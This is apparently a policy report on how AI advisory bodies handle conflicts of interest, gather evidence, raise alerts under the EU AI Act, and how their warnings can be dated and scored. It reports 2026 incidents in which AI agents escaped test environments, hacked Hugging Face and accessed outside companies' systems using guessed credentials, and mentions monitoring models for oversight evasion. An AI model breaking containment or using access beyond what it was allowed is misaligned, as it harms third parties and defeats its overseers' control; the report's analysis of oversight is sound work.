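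The FDA also allows members to take part when they merely appear to lack impartiality, such as through a close relationship with one of the parties. It granted 123 of these permissions between fiscal years 2018 and 2024, and federal rules generally prevent it from publishing them. It had still not issued guidance on how it judges financial interests that fall short of disqualifying a member, more than 13 years after Congress told it to. An AI body could do better with very little effort by publishing each exception with a one-sentence explanation.

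#### Seat limits

Some FDA committees have one seat for an industry representative, who cannot vote and is not subject to the conflict rules. In April 2025 the agency said it would remove these members wherever the law allowed. This probably changes little, because companies still present their own case at the meetings.

Limits on company and funder representation matter more on bodies that write by consensus, where any member can argue over a phrase. The EU's panel allows no members from AI providers. That is defensible because the panel may have to accuse a company of creating systemic risk, but it means the panel must learn about unreleased models some other way. A body with a broader remit could include a few people from companies but cap each company or funder at, say, two of 24 seats. This cap would cover a foundation's grantees as well as a developer's staff, though nobody has measured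 whether it would improve the advice.

#### Cooling-off periods

A waiting period before someone joins an advisory body does the most harm in AI, because a researcher who leaves a laboratory and waits two years would arrive with outdated knowledge. The wait also leaves the largest conflict in place if they still hold shares in the company, and shares in a private company can be hard to sell. Requiring them to sell, or to stay out of matters that affect the company until they can, would remove more of the conflict and keep their knowledge more current.

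A waiting period after members leave is the only safeguard here that directly addresses the hope of a later job. It doesn't make anyone's knowledge less current, but some people will refuse to join because of it. An industry-wide bar would be out of proportion for an unpaid adviser who gave eight days a year. It seems better to bar such advisers, for a year, only from paid work for companies whose models or conduct they advised on. Full-time secretariat staff see more and could reasonably accept a longer bar.

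#### Published dissent

None of these rules addresses bias from a shared outlook, and readers can't tell how far advice depends on a company's data without a direct statement of what the company withheld. A charter could require that statement and also require the body to publish any member's dissent alongside its advice, unsigned if the member prefers. If the EU's expert group had worked under such a rule, its guidelines would have included Metzinger's red lines next to the wording that replaced them.

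## Getting current evidence and raising an alert

A body with no company employees among its members, such as the EU's Scientific Panel, has five main sources on what the newest models can do: published papers, company briefings, test results from an in-house technical institute, incident reports and, where the law allows, formal demands for information. The most current of these sources tend to be the least independent.

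### Ranking the sources

In the table, 1 is best and 5 is worst. The ranks are rough judgments, and "independence" means independence from the companies.

| Source | Freshness | Independence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house test results | 2 | 2 | Testers usually need the company's permission to test an unreleased model |
| Company briefings | 1 | 5 | The company picks what to show |
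| Published papers | 5 | 1 | Newer models have often replaced the ones tested |
| Incident reports | 3 | 4 | They cover only what a company noticed and disclosed |
| Legal demands | 4 | 3 | They take weeks, and the company still writes the answer |

In-house testing, such as the UK AI Security Institute's work on Mythos, is the only source that ranks near the top on both counts. According to the EU AI Act Newsletter, Farrell points out that the British approach still relies on companies' goodwill, and recommends combining British technical expertise with the EU's legal powers.

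The EU has the powers but fewer testers, with 36 staff in the AI Office's evaluation unit when those powers took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission has therefore hired outside specialists, including METR, to help its regulators spot signs of models evading human oversight, The Irish Times (2026) reported in March. A contractor's tests are about as useful to an advisory body as an institute's if the contract lets the body see them. The AI Office has also held a workshop on how qualified and independent outside evaluators should be, and published the results in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

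The European Commission's 2025 regulation on the panel also lets the Commission appoint members to evaluate a model. The Commission must then check whether this work could compromise any of their existing panel tasks and, if so, reassign those tasks. For a member who has moved away from technical work, a few weeks of testing would probably be more useful than briefings.

Company briefings can cover models that nobody outside has seen, but advisers cannot tell what the company left out. When OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about their security incidents in 2026, the office judged the documents insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Advisers can at least take briefings in public. If three members of the EU panel ask, the chair may have the secretariat organise a hearing with outside parties, and the secretariat must publish who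 took part and what the hearing concluded. Company staff who speak at such a hearing are on record, so advisers can more easily go back to them when a later model contradicts what they said.

Incident reports describe what a model actually did, not just what a test suggests it could do. They also show how a company's safeguards work in practice, which advisers can rarely learn from a capability score. But companies write most of these reports and can only include what they have noticed.

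A legal demand makes it riskier for a company to leave something out, because under the AI Act the Commission can fine a provider for an incomplete or misleading answer. But the process is slow. The Commission sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies in late August 2026, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, was still assessing the responses on 9 October, according to Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026). Three advocacy groups argued in an open letter, which Uuk summarises, that the Act's strictest duties still rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify those claims, for example on computing power and evaluation results. Until it can, a legal demand mostly gets the regulator a more complete account from the company itself.

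The panel can ask the Commission to make such a demand on its behalf. The rapporteur for one of the panel's tasks must make the request, and a third of the panel (20 of 60) must authorise it. The rapporteur must show that the task can't be done without the information and that the request covers only what the task needs. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide. If it agrees and the company answers, only the rapporteur and the two contributors may see the reply, and only for a limited time.

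Because of these delays, a body should base its regular assessments on test results and use incident reports to choose its questions. It should reserve legal demands for facts that only the company holds, such as how many times a model has broken out of a test environment.

### Keeping advice current between reports

The International AI Safety Report shows how quickly published evidence ages. About a hundred experts contribute to it, and its chair is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who now also sits on the EU panel. Writing on the first full edition ended on 5 December 2024, and the report came out at the end of January 2025. In between, OpenAI announced test results for its new model o3 that went well beyond what the text described, so Bengio added a note at the front.

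The team then began issuing short "key updates" between full reports. The first, in October 2025, covered capabilities and their implications for risk, and the second, in November, covered technical safeguards. The next full report followed in February 2026. A narrow update is much quicker to write because the experts do not have to revise every chapter. Even so, readers waited more than eight months for the first update, and the best models changed several times in that period.

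The UN's scientific panel on AI reports less often. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 to write one summary report a year, and its co-chairs can brief the Assembly up to twice a year. UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary* (2026) covers a briefing on 19 June 2026, when governments were still waiting for the panel's first report, ten months after its creation. The EU's delegation said it looked forward to the report, according to EEAS's *EU Statement* (2026). The briefings could carry news between reports, but their dates follow the Assembly's calendar, and the June briefing took place about a month before an OpenAI agent broke out of a test.

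Updates of this kind help with subjects that a body already covers, but it needs horizon scanning to find new ones. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE), which advises the Commission, leaves this to SAEGE, a separate team that gathers knowledge for the group. This division of labour suits part-time advisers. SAEGE published its first horizon scan on 13 October 2026. The EGE issued a statement on the scan two days later, according to the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. The EGE can also start work on its own initiative, so it can act on something in the scan before a department asks. But the scan came out about three months after the OpenAI agent's escape, too late to warn of that kind of incident.

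Review dates are the cheapest of these methods, and a body can set them with a little arithmetic. Suppose it advises that models cannot yet complete a certain kind of task, which takes a human expert *L* hours. If the best model's time horizon is *H* hours and horizons double every *D* months, models will reach the task in about

t = D × log₂(L / H)

months. Take a task that fills a 40-hour working week. In January 2026 the best time horizon on METR's measure was about five hours, which is three doublings short. At roughly six months per doubling, the claim would hold until mid-2027. By 5 March a newer model's estimate was about twelve hours, and the same sum gives January 2027. Seven weeks had taken six months off the life of the advice. At the top of the uncertainty range for that model, 66 hours, the claim was already false.

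The formula is crude, because METR measures time horizons on software tasks and other work may follow a different curve. But it shows why a date alone is not enough. For a claim like this one, the review trigger called for in the UK code could be a new model with a time horizon above, say, 20 hours. The secretariat can watch for that between meetings.

### The qualified alert, step by step

A qualified alert lets the EU panel interrupt the AI Office's agenda. The steps below come from the Commission's 2025 regulation and artificialintelligenceact.eu's account of Article 90 of the AI Act.

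1. Members can start preparing an alert at any time, without a request from the AI Office.
2. They need grounds. Either they have reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or they suspect that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The law presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). The Commission can also decide that a smaller model is equivalent.
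3. The alert has to include contact details for the provider, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons.
4. At least a simple majority of all members, 31 of 60, must vote for it.
5. The panel sends it through a secure channel, which also lets the panel correct or withdraw it later.
6. The AI Office has two weeks to deal with a complete alert. It can ask for more information, and the alert does not count as complete until the answer arrives.
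7. The office either closes the alert or takes action, by demanding information, evaluating the model or requesting changes from the provider. Before acting it must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states. Three panel members then advise the Commission on what to do.

The vote is hard to win because a member who doesn't reply in effect votes no. If 40 of the 60 part-time members answer within a week, the 31 votes needed are 78% of those cast. The panel's rules of procedure can provide for a "silence procedure", in which a proposal passes unless members object by a deadline. That would solve the turnout problem, though an alert would carry less weight if most members had never opened it.

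Evidence is a bigger difficulty. Only an appointed rapporteur can request company information, so members who start an alert themselves may have to rely on what is already public. Even if the panel obtains company documents, only three members can read them, so at least 28 of the 31 votes would come from members relying on their colleagues' reading of the evidence.

Asking first is also slow, taking about ten weeks without counting drafting and voting. The AI Office has two weeks to decide on the panel's request, the Commission took at least six weeks to receive and read answers to the August demands, and the office then has two more weeks to process the alert.

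The AI Office has a lot of control over the process. It runs the panel's secretariat together with the Commission's Joint Research Centre, and the panel can adopt its rules of procedure only with the secretariat's agreement. When the office refuses a request for information, it must tell the panel why. The regulation does not require it to explain why it closes an alert, although that is the more serious decision. Requiring an explanation, even a short confidential one, would let members learn what evidence the office finds convincing.

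### The incidents of 2026

Companies' duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, a year before the AI Office's full powers. The Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts to monitor the models during that year, according to *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025). But the Commission did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, so the panel could not have sent any alerts for the first ten months.

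In July an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 31 July senior Commission officials responded that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026).

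Politicians spoke up before the panel did. In August, Virkkunen warned that humans could lose control of AI (The Express Tribune, *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control*, 2026). On 16 September, the Commission's president called for slowing the most advanced models (Euronews, *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026). Two days later, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. The model had found information online and guessed credentials that it treated as within the scope of the test (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026).

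The panel held its special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October, ten weeks after the officials' first response. The European Commission lists the meeting's subjects as the loss-of-control incidents, whether people can still monitor what models do, and recursive self-improvement.

Members then supplied questions for the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission, the office asked both companies about every instance of a model breaching containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices. The first question was probably the most valuable, because it required the companies to account for incidents they had not made public, and the answers could show whether July's escapes were isolated accidents.

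It is less clear how much the panel added. By 14 October, five days after the meeting, the AI Office had already sent requests to both companies (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). In November the Commission was asking them for more, according to a press report that Uuk summarises. The questions in that report closely match the ones above, and they also covered reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, which was on the panel's agenda on 9 October. The panel's questions therefore most likely went into the later round, and the question about monitoring may well have started with its members.

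All these incidents happened during tests, and lawyers told reporters that the AI Act doesn't cover testing because of its exemption for research. Virkkunen maintains that the law covers a model's whole life cycle. If the lawyers are right, the panel could send a well-founded alert about a model in testing to an office with no power to act on it. It would help the panel to have the Commission's legal view in writing before it needs to vote.

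### Warning or reacting

As of late November 2026, the Commission had not announced a qualified alert. Its web page on the panel, updated on 5 November, describes the special meeting and lists alerts only as one of the panel's duties. Its account of the panel's 23 November meeting covers members' questions and the planning of their first projects.

That does not prove that the panel has sent no alerts. The secretariat must publish the panel's "opinions or recommendations", but it can withhold business secrets and anything that touches the EU's strategic interests, and the regulation doesn't clearly require it to publish alerts at all. An alert that named a company could easily stay confidential. Still, the panel seems unlikely to have sent one. Its members were still working out what to study, and the Commission, keen to show that its new rules worked, would have had good reason to mention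 an alert.

The panel was reacting to the incidents of 2026. Its first known contribution came after the companies' disclosures, the Commission's first round of requests, and public statements by Virkkunen and the Commission's president. The members are not mainly to blame, since they had been in post for only about seven weeks when the OpenAI agent escaped.

With hindsight, an earlier warning was possible. The British institute published its tests of a frontier model's hacking ability in April. Anyone could then have asked, without inside information, whether companies were running such models in environments the models could not break out of. A panel working since August 2025, as the Commission's plan assumed, would have had about three months between those tests and the first escape to raise the question.

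The panel has a better chance of giving early warning on the other two subjects of the October meeting, the risks that models become too hard to monitor or start to sharply speed up their own development. An alert on either would be early enough if it came before the first public failure.

### False alarms and silence

A panel that waits for certainty will always be late, and one that sounds the alarm too often will lose its audience. The choice can be put as a simple inequality. Let *p* be the chance that a suspected danger is real, *S* the harm that an alert would prevent if it is, and *F* the cost of a false alarm. An alert is worth sending when

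pS > (1 − p)F, which means p > F / (F + S)

If *S* is 19 times *F*, the panel should send an alert whenever it thinks the chance is above 5%. Few scientists would publish a claim with odds that low, so a panel of mostly academics may tend to stay silent too long.

*S* depends on the harm that the alert itself prevents. By October the AI Office had its powers and was already questioning both companies. An alert would have added a two-week deadline and a formal decision but probably little else, so the panel's apparent silence was reasonable. The same alert would have been far more useful in June, when the AI Office did not yet have its full powers and no incident had pushed it to act.

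False alarms can do damage. In 1976 American health officials, supported by outside experts, feared a swine flu pandemic and persuaded the government to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million people were vaccinated. The pandemic never came, and the government stopped the programme after reports that some recipients had developed a rare paralysing illness. Much of the harm came from tying the warning to a mass response. The EU's procedure avoids that mistake, because an alert only requires the AI Office to decide whether to investigate further.

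An unfounded alert would still use up scarce staff time. The evaluation unit's 36 people have about 360 working days between them in the two weeks allowed for one alert. METR spent nearly 140 on a single question at Anthropic, so the whole unit could do between two and three studies of that size in that time. A few weak alerts in the same month could leave little time for the unit's other work.

Lost credibility may do more harm. Suppose that after several false alarms the AI Office acts on only a quarter of the panel's alerts. Each alert then prevents a quarter as much harm on average, and with the same figures as before, the threshold for raising an alert rises from 5% to about 17%. The panel could no longer justify alerts about some dangers that it could have raised before.

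At present, though, failing to send a needed alert looks like a greater danger than sending a mistaken one. The panel has probably never sent an alert, the procedure keeps the consequences of a mistake small, and the 31-vote requirement already filters out the concerns of a small group. An alert can also stay confidential, which limits the harm to a company that turns out to have done nothing wrong.

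The panel could make silence less likely by agreeing on triggers in advance. The regulation lets it add more specific procedures for alerts. It could, for example, require members to vote within five working days whenever a provider confirms that a model has entered a system outside its test environment. Under that rule, members would have voted on the Hugging Face hack by early August. They might well have voted no, but they would have had to consider the question two months before Virkkunen met them.

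The Commission could let members who are preparing an alert request information without an appointed rapporteur. It could also publish each alert once the AI Office has closed it, including the date and the reasons but leaving out trade secrets. Outsiders could then count the false alarms and compare the dates with later incidents to see which dangers the panel had missed.

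## Measuring whether a body noticed a risk early or late

To compare an advisory body's warnings with later events, a researcher needs a dated statement, a dated event and a rule for what counts as a warning. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) took this approach to older hazards such as asbestos. Experts on each hazard dated the early warnings and described how people had used or ignored them. Slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) list the questions these experts answered, starting with the date of the first plausible warning. For an AI advisory body, the relevant date is when the body itself gave the warning, even if scientists elsewhere had given it years before.

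### The method

1. Choose one risk and define it before reading any of the body's documents. Misuse means people using AI to do harm, such as fraud or cyberattacks. Loss of control means AI systems acting against their operators' intentions in ways that people cannot reliably stop. Pace of capability means AI improving faster than institutions can adapt.
2. Collect the body's reports, minutes, letters and evidence to parliament, and note when it first and last met.
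3. Find its earliest statement on the risk at each of the three grades in the table below.
4. Subtract the date of each statement from each reference date, in calendar months. The result is the lead time, which is negative if the statement came after the event.
5. Ask a second person to grade the same statements without seeing the first set of grades.
6. Record what the government did about the risk, and when, in a separate column.

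| Grade | What the statement must do | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | Name the risk | "Advanced AI may become hard to control." |
| Specific warning | Say what kind of system could cause what harm, and how | "AI agents that can hack may break out of the systems companies test them in." |
| Recommendation | Ask a named organisation to take a particular step against the risk | "The department should require companies to report every such escape." |

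Many of these bodies meet about once a quarter, so a gap of three months or less is weak evidence of how attentive the members were. It seems fair to call a body early if its lead time is above three months, late if it is below minus three months, and level otherwise.

If the search finds no statement, the entry should be "none found", with the date of the search. A silent body that still meets is late by at least the time since the reference date. A body that closed before the event could not have reacted, so its silence should not count as lateness.

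Under these rules, the best-known warning about AI counts only as a mention. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The one-sentence statement doesn't explain how AI might cause extinction or call on anyone in particular to act, so an official could agree with it and still not know what to do next.

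Graders will disagree, so the method needs two. For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), two people judged whether each of 400 sentences from news coverage treated AI as a danger, and they agreed on more than 75%. Publishing the sentence behind each grade would let readers check the borderline cases.

### Four reference dates

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in May 2020. It listed misinformation, phishing and fraudulent academic essays among the model's possible misuses, and warned that better models would make misuse easier. The warning was specific, although the paper judged the threat from less skilled attackers "not immediate" after OpenAI's researchers monitored online forums. The paper also found that performance kept improving as models grew, which is relevant to how fast capabilities advance. Its discussion of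 wider effects covers misuse, bias and energy use, so May 2020 is a poor reference date for loss of control.

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, according to HISTORY.com's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025). This date can be used to test whether a body was ahead of the general public. In the study of news coverage, one grader found that AI was the source of danger in 35% of danger-related sentences before the release and 64% after it. The other grader's figures were 31% and 67.5%. Warning about AI therefore took much less insight in 2023 than in 2021.

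However, the change in coverage came mostly from particular abuses such as fraud. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of opinion pieces in Sweden, found more emphasis on short-term risks after ChatGPT's release and little discussion of long-term ones. The release is therefore a good reference date for misuse but a weaker one for loss of control.

The extinction statement was published on 30 May 2023, signed by the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and by two of the field's most eminent scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Advisers on AI could hardly have missed it, but they could have disagreed with it. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) criticises the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, for treating the statement as the common view of experts who were in fact deeply divided. A council that discussed the statement and rejected it had still noticed the risk, and its record should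 include the rejection.

On **21 July 2026**, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, the first of that summer's disclosures. Anthropic followed nine days later, and the earliest of its own incidents dated from April, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Advisers could not have reacted to an incident that its developer had not yet found, so the disclosure date is fairer than the incident date. It is also the most lenient of the four dates, since any body that had raised loss of control in the previous six years would count as early.

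### An invented example

Suppose a country's AI council first met in January 2021, and the risk in question is loss of control. The council, its documents and all its dates are invented.

In its first report, in March 2021, the council said that advanced AI might become hard to control. In January 2023 it warned that AI agents could break out of test environments, and in September 2023 it recommended that companies report such escapes to the government. The table gives the lead time of each statement in months.

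| Invented statement | GPT-3 paper, May 2020 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Incidents, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention, March 2021 | −10 (late) | +20 (early) | +26 (early) | +64 (early) |
| Specific warning, January 2023 | −32 (late) | −2 (level) | +4 (early) | +42 (early) |
| Recommendation, September 2023 | −40 (late) | −10 (late) | −4 (late) | +34 (early) |

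From the same table, a friendly minister could correctly say that the council was more than five years early, and a critic that its recommendation came ten months late. To avoid picking a flattering number afterwards, a researcher should choose a main reference date and grade before searching the documents. For loss of control, comparing the specific warning with May 2023 seems the most reasonable choice, and it makes this council four months early.

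The May 2020 column is unfair to the council, which did not exist then, so counting from its first meeting is more useful. The council took two months from that meeting to mention the risk, 24 to give a specific warning and 32 to make a recommendation.

Now suppose the government made reporting compulsory in April 2025, 19 months after the recommendation and 15 months before the incidents. The council's advice would have been early enough to matter, but the government would have taken more than half of the 34 months available to act on it. A single score for both would hide this difference. Researchers at the University of Reading also found that they needed to separate warnings from responses when they reconstructed the 2021 floods in Luxembourg. Scientists had given warnings, but under the country's warning system people tended not to act until they were certain.

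How much lead time a government needs depends on the remedy. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, found that several American measures took more than a year from proposal to enactment, and one took 664 days (about 22 months). A four-month lead would be of little use if the remedy were a law like that, but might be enough to change a testing institute's procedures.

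### How the score can mislead

All four reference dates mark events that turned out to matter, which an adviser in 2021 did not know. That year, forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7% by June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The actual score was 50.3%, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). A committee that expected slow progress in 2021 was wrong, but so were dedicated forecasters. The European Environment Agency asked its authors to judge past decisions in the "spirit of the times", according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. A researcher can do this for AI by recording, next to each lead time, what well-informed people were saying in the same month.

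Vague warnings make a body look more perceptive than it was, because a statement like "AI may bring serious challenges" fits almost any future. Even words that sound more exact, such as "likely", mean different things to different readers. A National Academies volume describes how the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her team asked some of the best forecasters in a large tournament what such terms meant to them. The probability ranges they gave were on average about twice as wide as those in the official standards for American intelligence analysts. Mellers also pointed out that nobody can score such words for accuracy.

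A date alone doesn't make a warning specific. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that most past predictions about AI had vague targets and that nobody tracked them systematically. It cites an analysis of 95 predictions in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts. A committee that says "human-level AI by 2035" without saying what such a system would do has mentioned the pace of AI progress but hasn't given a specific warning. A useful test is whether a reader could describe an event that would prove the statement wrong.

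If a warning includes a probability and a deadline, a researcher can score it as well as date it. The Brier score for a yes-or-no forecast is

(p − o)²

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A body that gave a 70% chance scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and lower is better. One forecast proves very little, and advisory bodies seldom make enough of them for an average to be meaningful.

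Unpublished advice, such as the AI Council's private letter on large language models, can make a body look silent when it was not. Evaluators should record such advice as "unknown" until someone releases it, then calculate two lead times, one from the day the body sent it and one from the day the public could read it, because a government that received a warning nine months before everyone else had nine more months to act.

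Members also issue warnings in their own names. Bengio signed the extinction statement three years before the European Commission appointed him to its Scientific Panel, so his signature can't count as a warning from the panel. Personal warnings still belong in a separate column. If several members of a council had publicly warned about a risk while the council said nothing, those members already knew about the risk, and the agenda or the drafting probably kept it out of the council's advice.

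Finally, some bodies were never asked to consider the risk. A committee on government purchasing, for example, has no particular duty to think about loss of control over AI. The researcher should note whether the charter covers the risk and who controls the agenda. Members who can add topics are responsible for their silence, but if an official writes the agenda, as at NAIAC, much of the responsibility for a late warning belongs to the department.

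### The case against warning early

A long lead time is good only if the risk deserved the attention. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes the Collingridge dilemma, in which a new technology is easiest to change when its effects are least certain and difficult to change by the time they are clear. People usually cite this as a reason to act early, but the paper also warns that detailed rules for a new technology can freeze early assumptions into law and limit what people learn from experience.

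Even just discussing a speculative risk takes up a committee's time. An item on loss of control at the AI Council's two-hour meeting in September 2022 would have left less time for subjects such as regulators' capacity, and members might reasonably have refused it.

Evidence from other fields suggests full-scale false alarms are rare. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, examined 88 cases in which critics said governments had regulated a risk that was not real. Hansen and Tickner confirmed only four as false alarms: the 1976 swine flu campaign, saccharin, food irradiation and a corn disease. About a third of the 88 were real risks, and in another third the science was still unsettled. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that an earlier version of this work used questionable criteria and labelled highly uncertain risks as real.

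Cox has a point, because the study's definition makes false alarms hard to find. It counted a case only if a government had regulated and later evidence showed with high confidence that the suspected risk was absent. An alarm that only took up a year of a committee's time did not count. The study therefore gives some reassurance about over-regulation but almost none about wasted attention, which is the more likely result of a part-time council's mistakes.

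A researcher can interpret a body's lead times by listing all of its specific warnings, including those about risks that nobody now worries about, and marking which came true. A council with long lead times and a dozen failed warnings may be warning about everything. But a warning can also look like a failure because it led people to prevent the harm. Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) describes conservation scientists' review of the issues they had flagged in 2016. One was unregulated fishing in the central Arctic, which international agreements had since partly averted. Warnings that led to action need their own category, since nobody can know what would have happened without them.

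### Published attempts at scoring

No published study appears to have measured lead times for AI advisory bodies, though several have graded related things.

Hung and colleagues come closest to measuring this. They graded 684 American federal documents on AI, including proposals that never became law, as having no, minimal or good coverage of each risk. Thirty-eight documents mentioned the risk of AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, and ten of those covered it well. Dangerous capabilities were mentioned in 123 documents and covered well in 40 of them. A language model did the grading, after a trial that compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*. Because the trial was small, anyone reusing the grades should check the important ones by hand.

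*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses 22 indicators to assess how well prepared 24 countries were for frontier AI as of 31 August 2026. A country that prepared in 2023 and one that rushed to prepare in July 2026 could therefore look the same. Carvão and colleagues score how strongly a proposal serves goals such as safety or national security, and those scores don't depend on timing either.

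Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism official, and his co-author R. P. Eddy studied why people ignore good warnings. According to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, their "Cassandra Coefficient" covers the person giving the warning, the issue, the decision-makers and the critics, and they applied it to AI among other subjects. It could help explain why a government did nothing after a council's warning, but it does not measure how early the warning came.

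The documents that Hung and colleagues graded could be a starting point for measuring lead times in the United States. A researcher would have to pick out the advisory bodies' own papers and find when each first appeared, because the study selected documents by their latest major activity.

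## The record in the United States

American advisers raised the possibility of people losing control of AI more than six years before the extinction statement of May 2023, but mostly set it aside. NAIAC gave its first clear warning about it five months after that statement.

Some of the best-known American documents on AI came from outside the standing bodies. Federal officials wrote the White House report of October 2016. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body, published its final report in 2021. Its executive director, Yll Bajraktari, later joined NAIAC, whose first report took up the commission's plans for a digital service academy and a part-time reserve of technologists. JASON, NAIAC, the president's science council (PCAST) and the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission are standing bodies, although JASON works on one commissioned study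 at a time.

The lead times below use one reference date for each risk: the GPT-3 paper (May 2020) for the pace of capability, ChatGPT (November 2022) for misuse, and the extinction statement (May 2023) for loss of control.

### General AI in 2016 and 2017

In 2016 the White House's National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Its AI subcommittee drew on five public workshops and 161 written responses. The council agreed with what it saw as the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. The covering letter called machines with broad, human-level intelligence very unlikely within 20 years. The council recognized that opinions varied, and cited a survey in which half of AI researchers gave at least even odds of human-level AI by 2040.

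They also described the loss-of-control scenario quite fully. AI systems might design successively better AI systems until people could neither understand nor control the result. But the council concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy" because the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the fears were justified: deal with today's security, privacy and safety problems, and fund research on the longer-term ones.

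That was a reasonable argument in 2016, when there was no frontier model to contain, but it works only if distant and present risks have the same remedies. Addressing biased software and self-driving cars would not have led anyone to require secure environments for testing models that can hack, or a system for reporting escapes, and both take time to set up. The report counts as a mention of loss of control, 79 months early, with a recorded decision not to act on it.

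The council did better on the pace of AI capability. It recommended that its AI subcommittee watch for milestones and report regularly to senior officials, that the government track progress abroad, and that companies tell the government when milestones were likely soon. It made these recommendations 43 months before the GPT-3 paper. The council also foresaw that commercial competition could make laboratories more secretive and progress harder to follow.

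One milestone turned out to be well chosen. Researchers had told the council that a system's ability to transfer what it learned on one task to others might be a sign that general AI was approaching. For example, a model trained to translate English into Spanish might then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian. In May 2020, GPT-3 could attempt many different language tasks after seeing a few examples of each, so anyone still checking the milestones would have had good reason to tell senior officials.

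MIRI, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, called the result "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) because the White House had acknowledged the debate and backed long-term research. The administration left office three months later. It is unclear how long the monitoring lasted, but by 2023 NAIAC was telling the government it needed consolidated analysis of AI progress, which suggests that any monitoring that continued was not enough.

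The Pentagon's research office had asked JASON more directly whether the breakthroughs needed for general machine intelligence had happened. In its statement of work, the office argued that the department must develop the science of such intelligence. JASON answered, "Generally speaking, no," in *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). It found enormous progress, but only within individual domains. It advised the Pentagon to keep its spending on general AI "modest" and to put more into AI that assists people. It also wrote that most computer scientists thought talk of existential threats "at best uninformed".

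JASON got a lot right. It saw that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, was advancing unusually fast, and it advised the Pentagon to have knowledgeable staff track the field. It warned that the technology was weak on reliability and resistance to attack, and that methods for verifying AI agents were immature. It also recognised that only organisations with huge data sets and many chips could do the most advanced work.

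JASON's mistake was to expect that deep learning "may impact AGI only modestly". People once thought that chess and Go would need human-like intelligence, but machines won at both with specialised methods, and JASON inferred that the next successes would be narrow too. The same report contains an argument against this inference. JASON discussed a picture of an accordion player on a street and asked whether a passer-by would put money in his bag. No system could discuss that question in 2016, but JASON thought deep learning might be able to, given a large enough record of human activity. Language models trained on vast amounts of text later became general in roughly this way.

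JASON's comments on loss of control count as a mention, 76 months early, and its advice to track the field counts as a recommendation on pace, 40 months early. These dates overstate JASON's foresight, because believing the report would have left a Pentagon official less prepared for general-purpose models. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a reply, so the report's effect on Pentagon spending is hard to judge.

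JASON and the White House both drew on the same Stanford study of AI, published in September 2016, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used separate sources. JASON quoted the study's finding that AI was no imminent threat to humankind.

### NAIAC's first report

NAIAC's *Year 1 Report* (2023) sets out 14 objectives and 24 recommended actions on trustworthy AI, research, the workforce and international cooperation. The report is dated May 2023, and the committee announced it on 22 June, according to Nextgov's *First AI advisory committee report stresses getting regulatory balance right* (2023).

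Six months after ChatGPT's release, the chair and vice-chair warned in the report's opening letter that people could misuse AI for cyber intrusions and misinformation. The report's closest reference to loss of control seems to be the phrase "direct and existential risks of harm" in a passage on international agreements, which is too vague to count as a mention because the report doesn't explain what the existential risks are. None of the 14 objectives names artificial general intelligence, although it is on the committee's statutory list of subjects.

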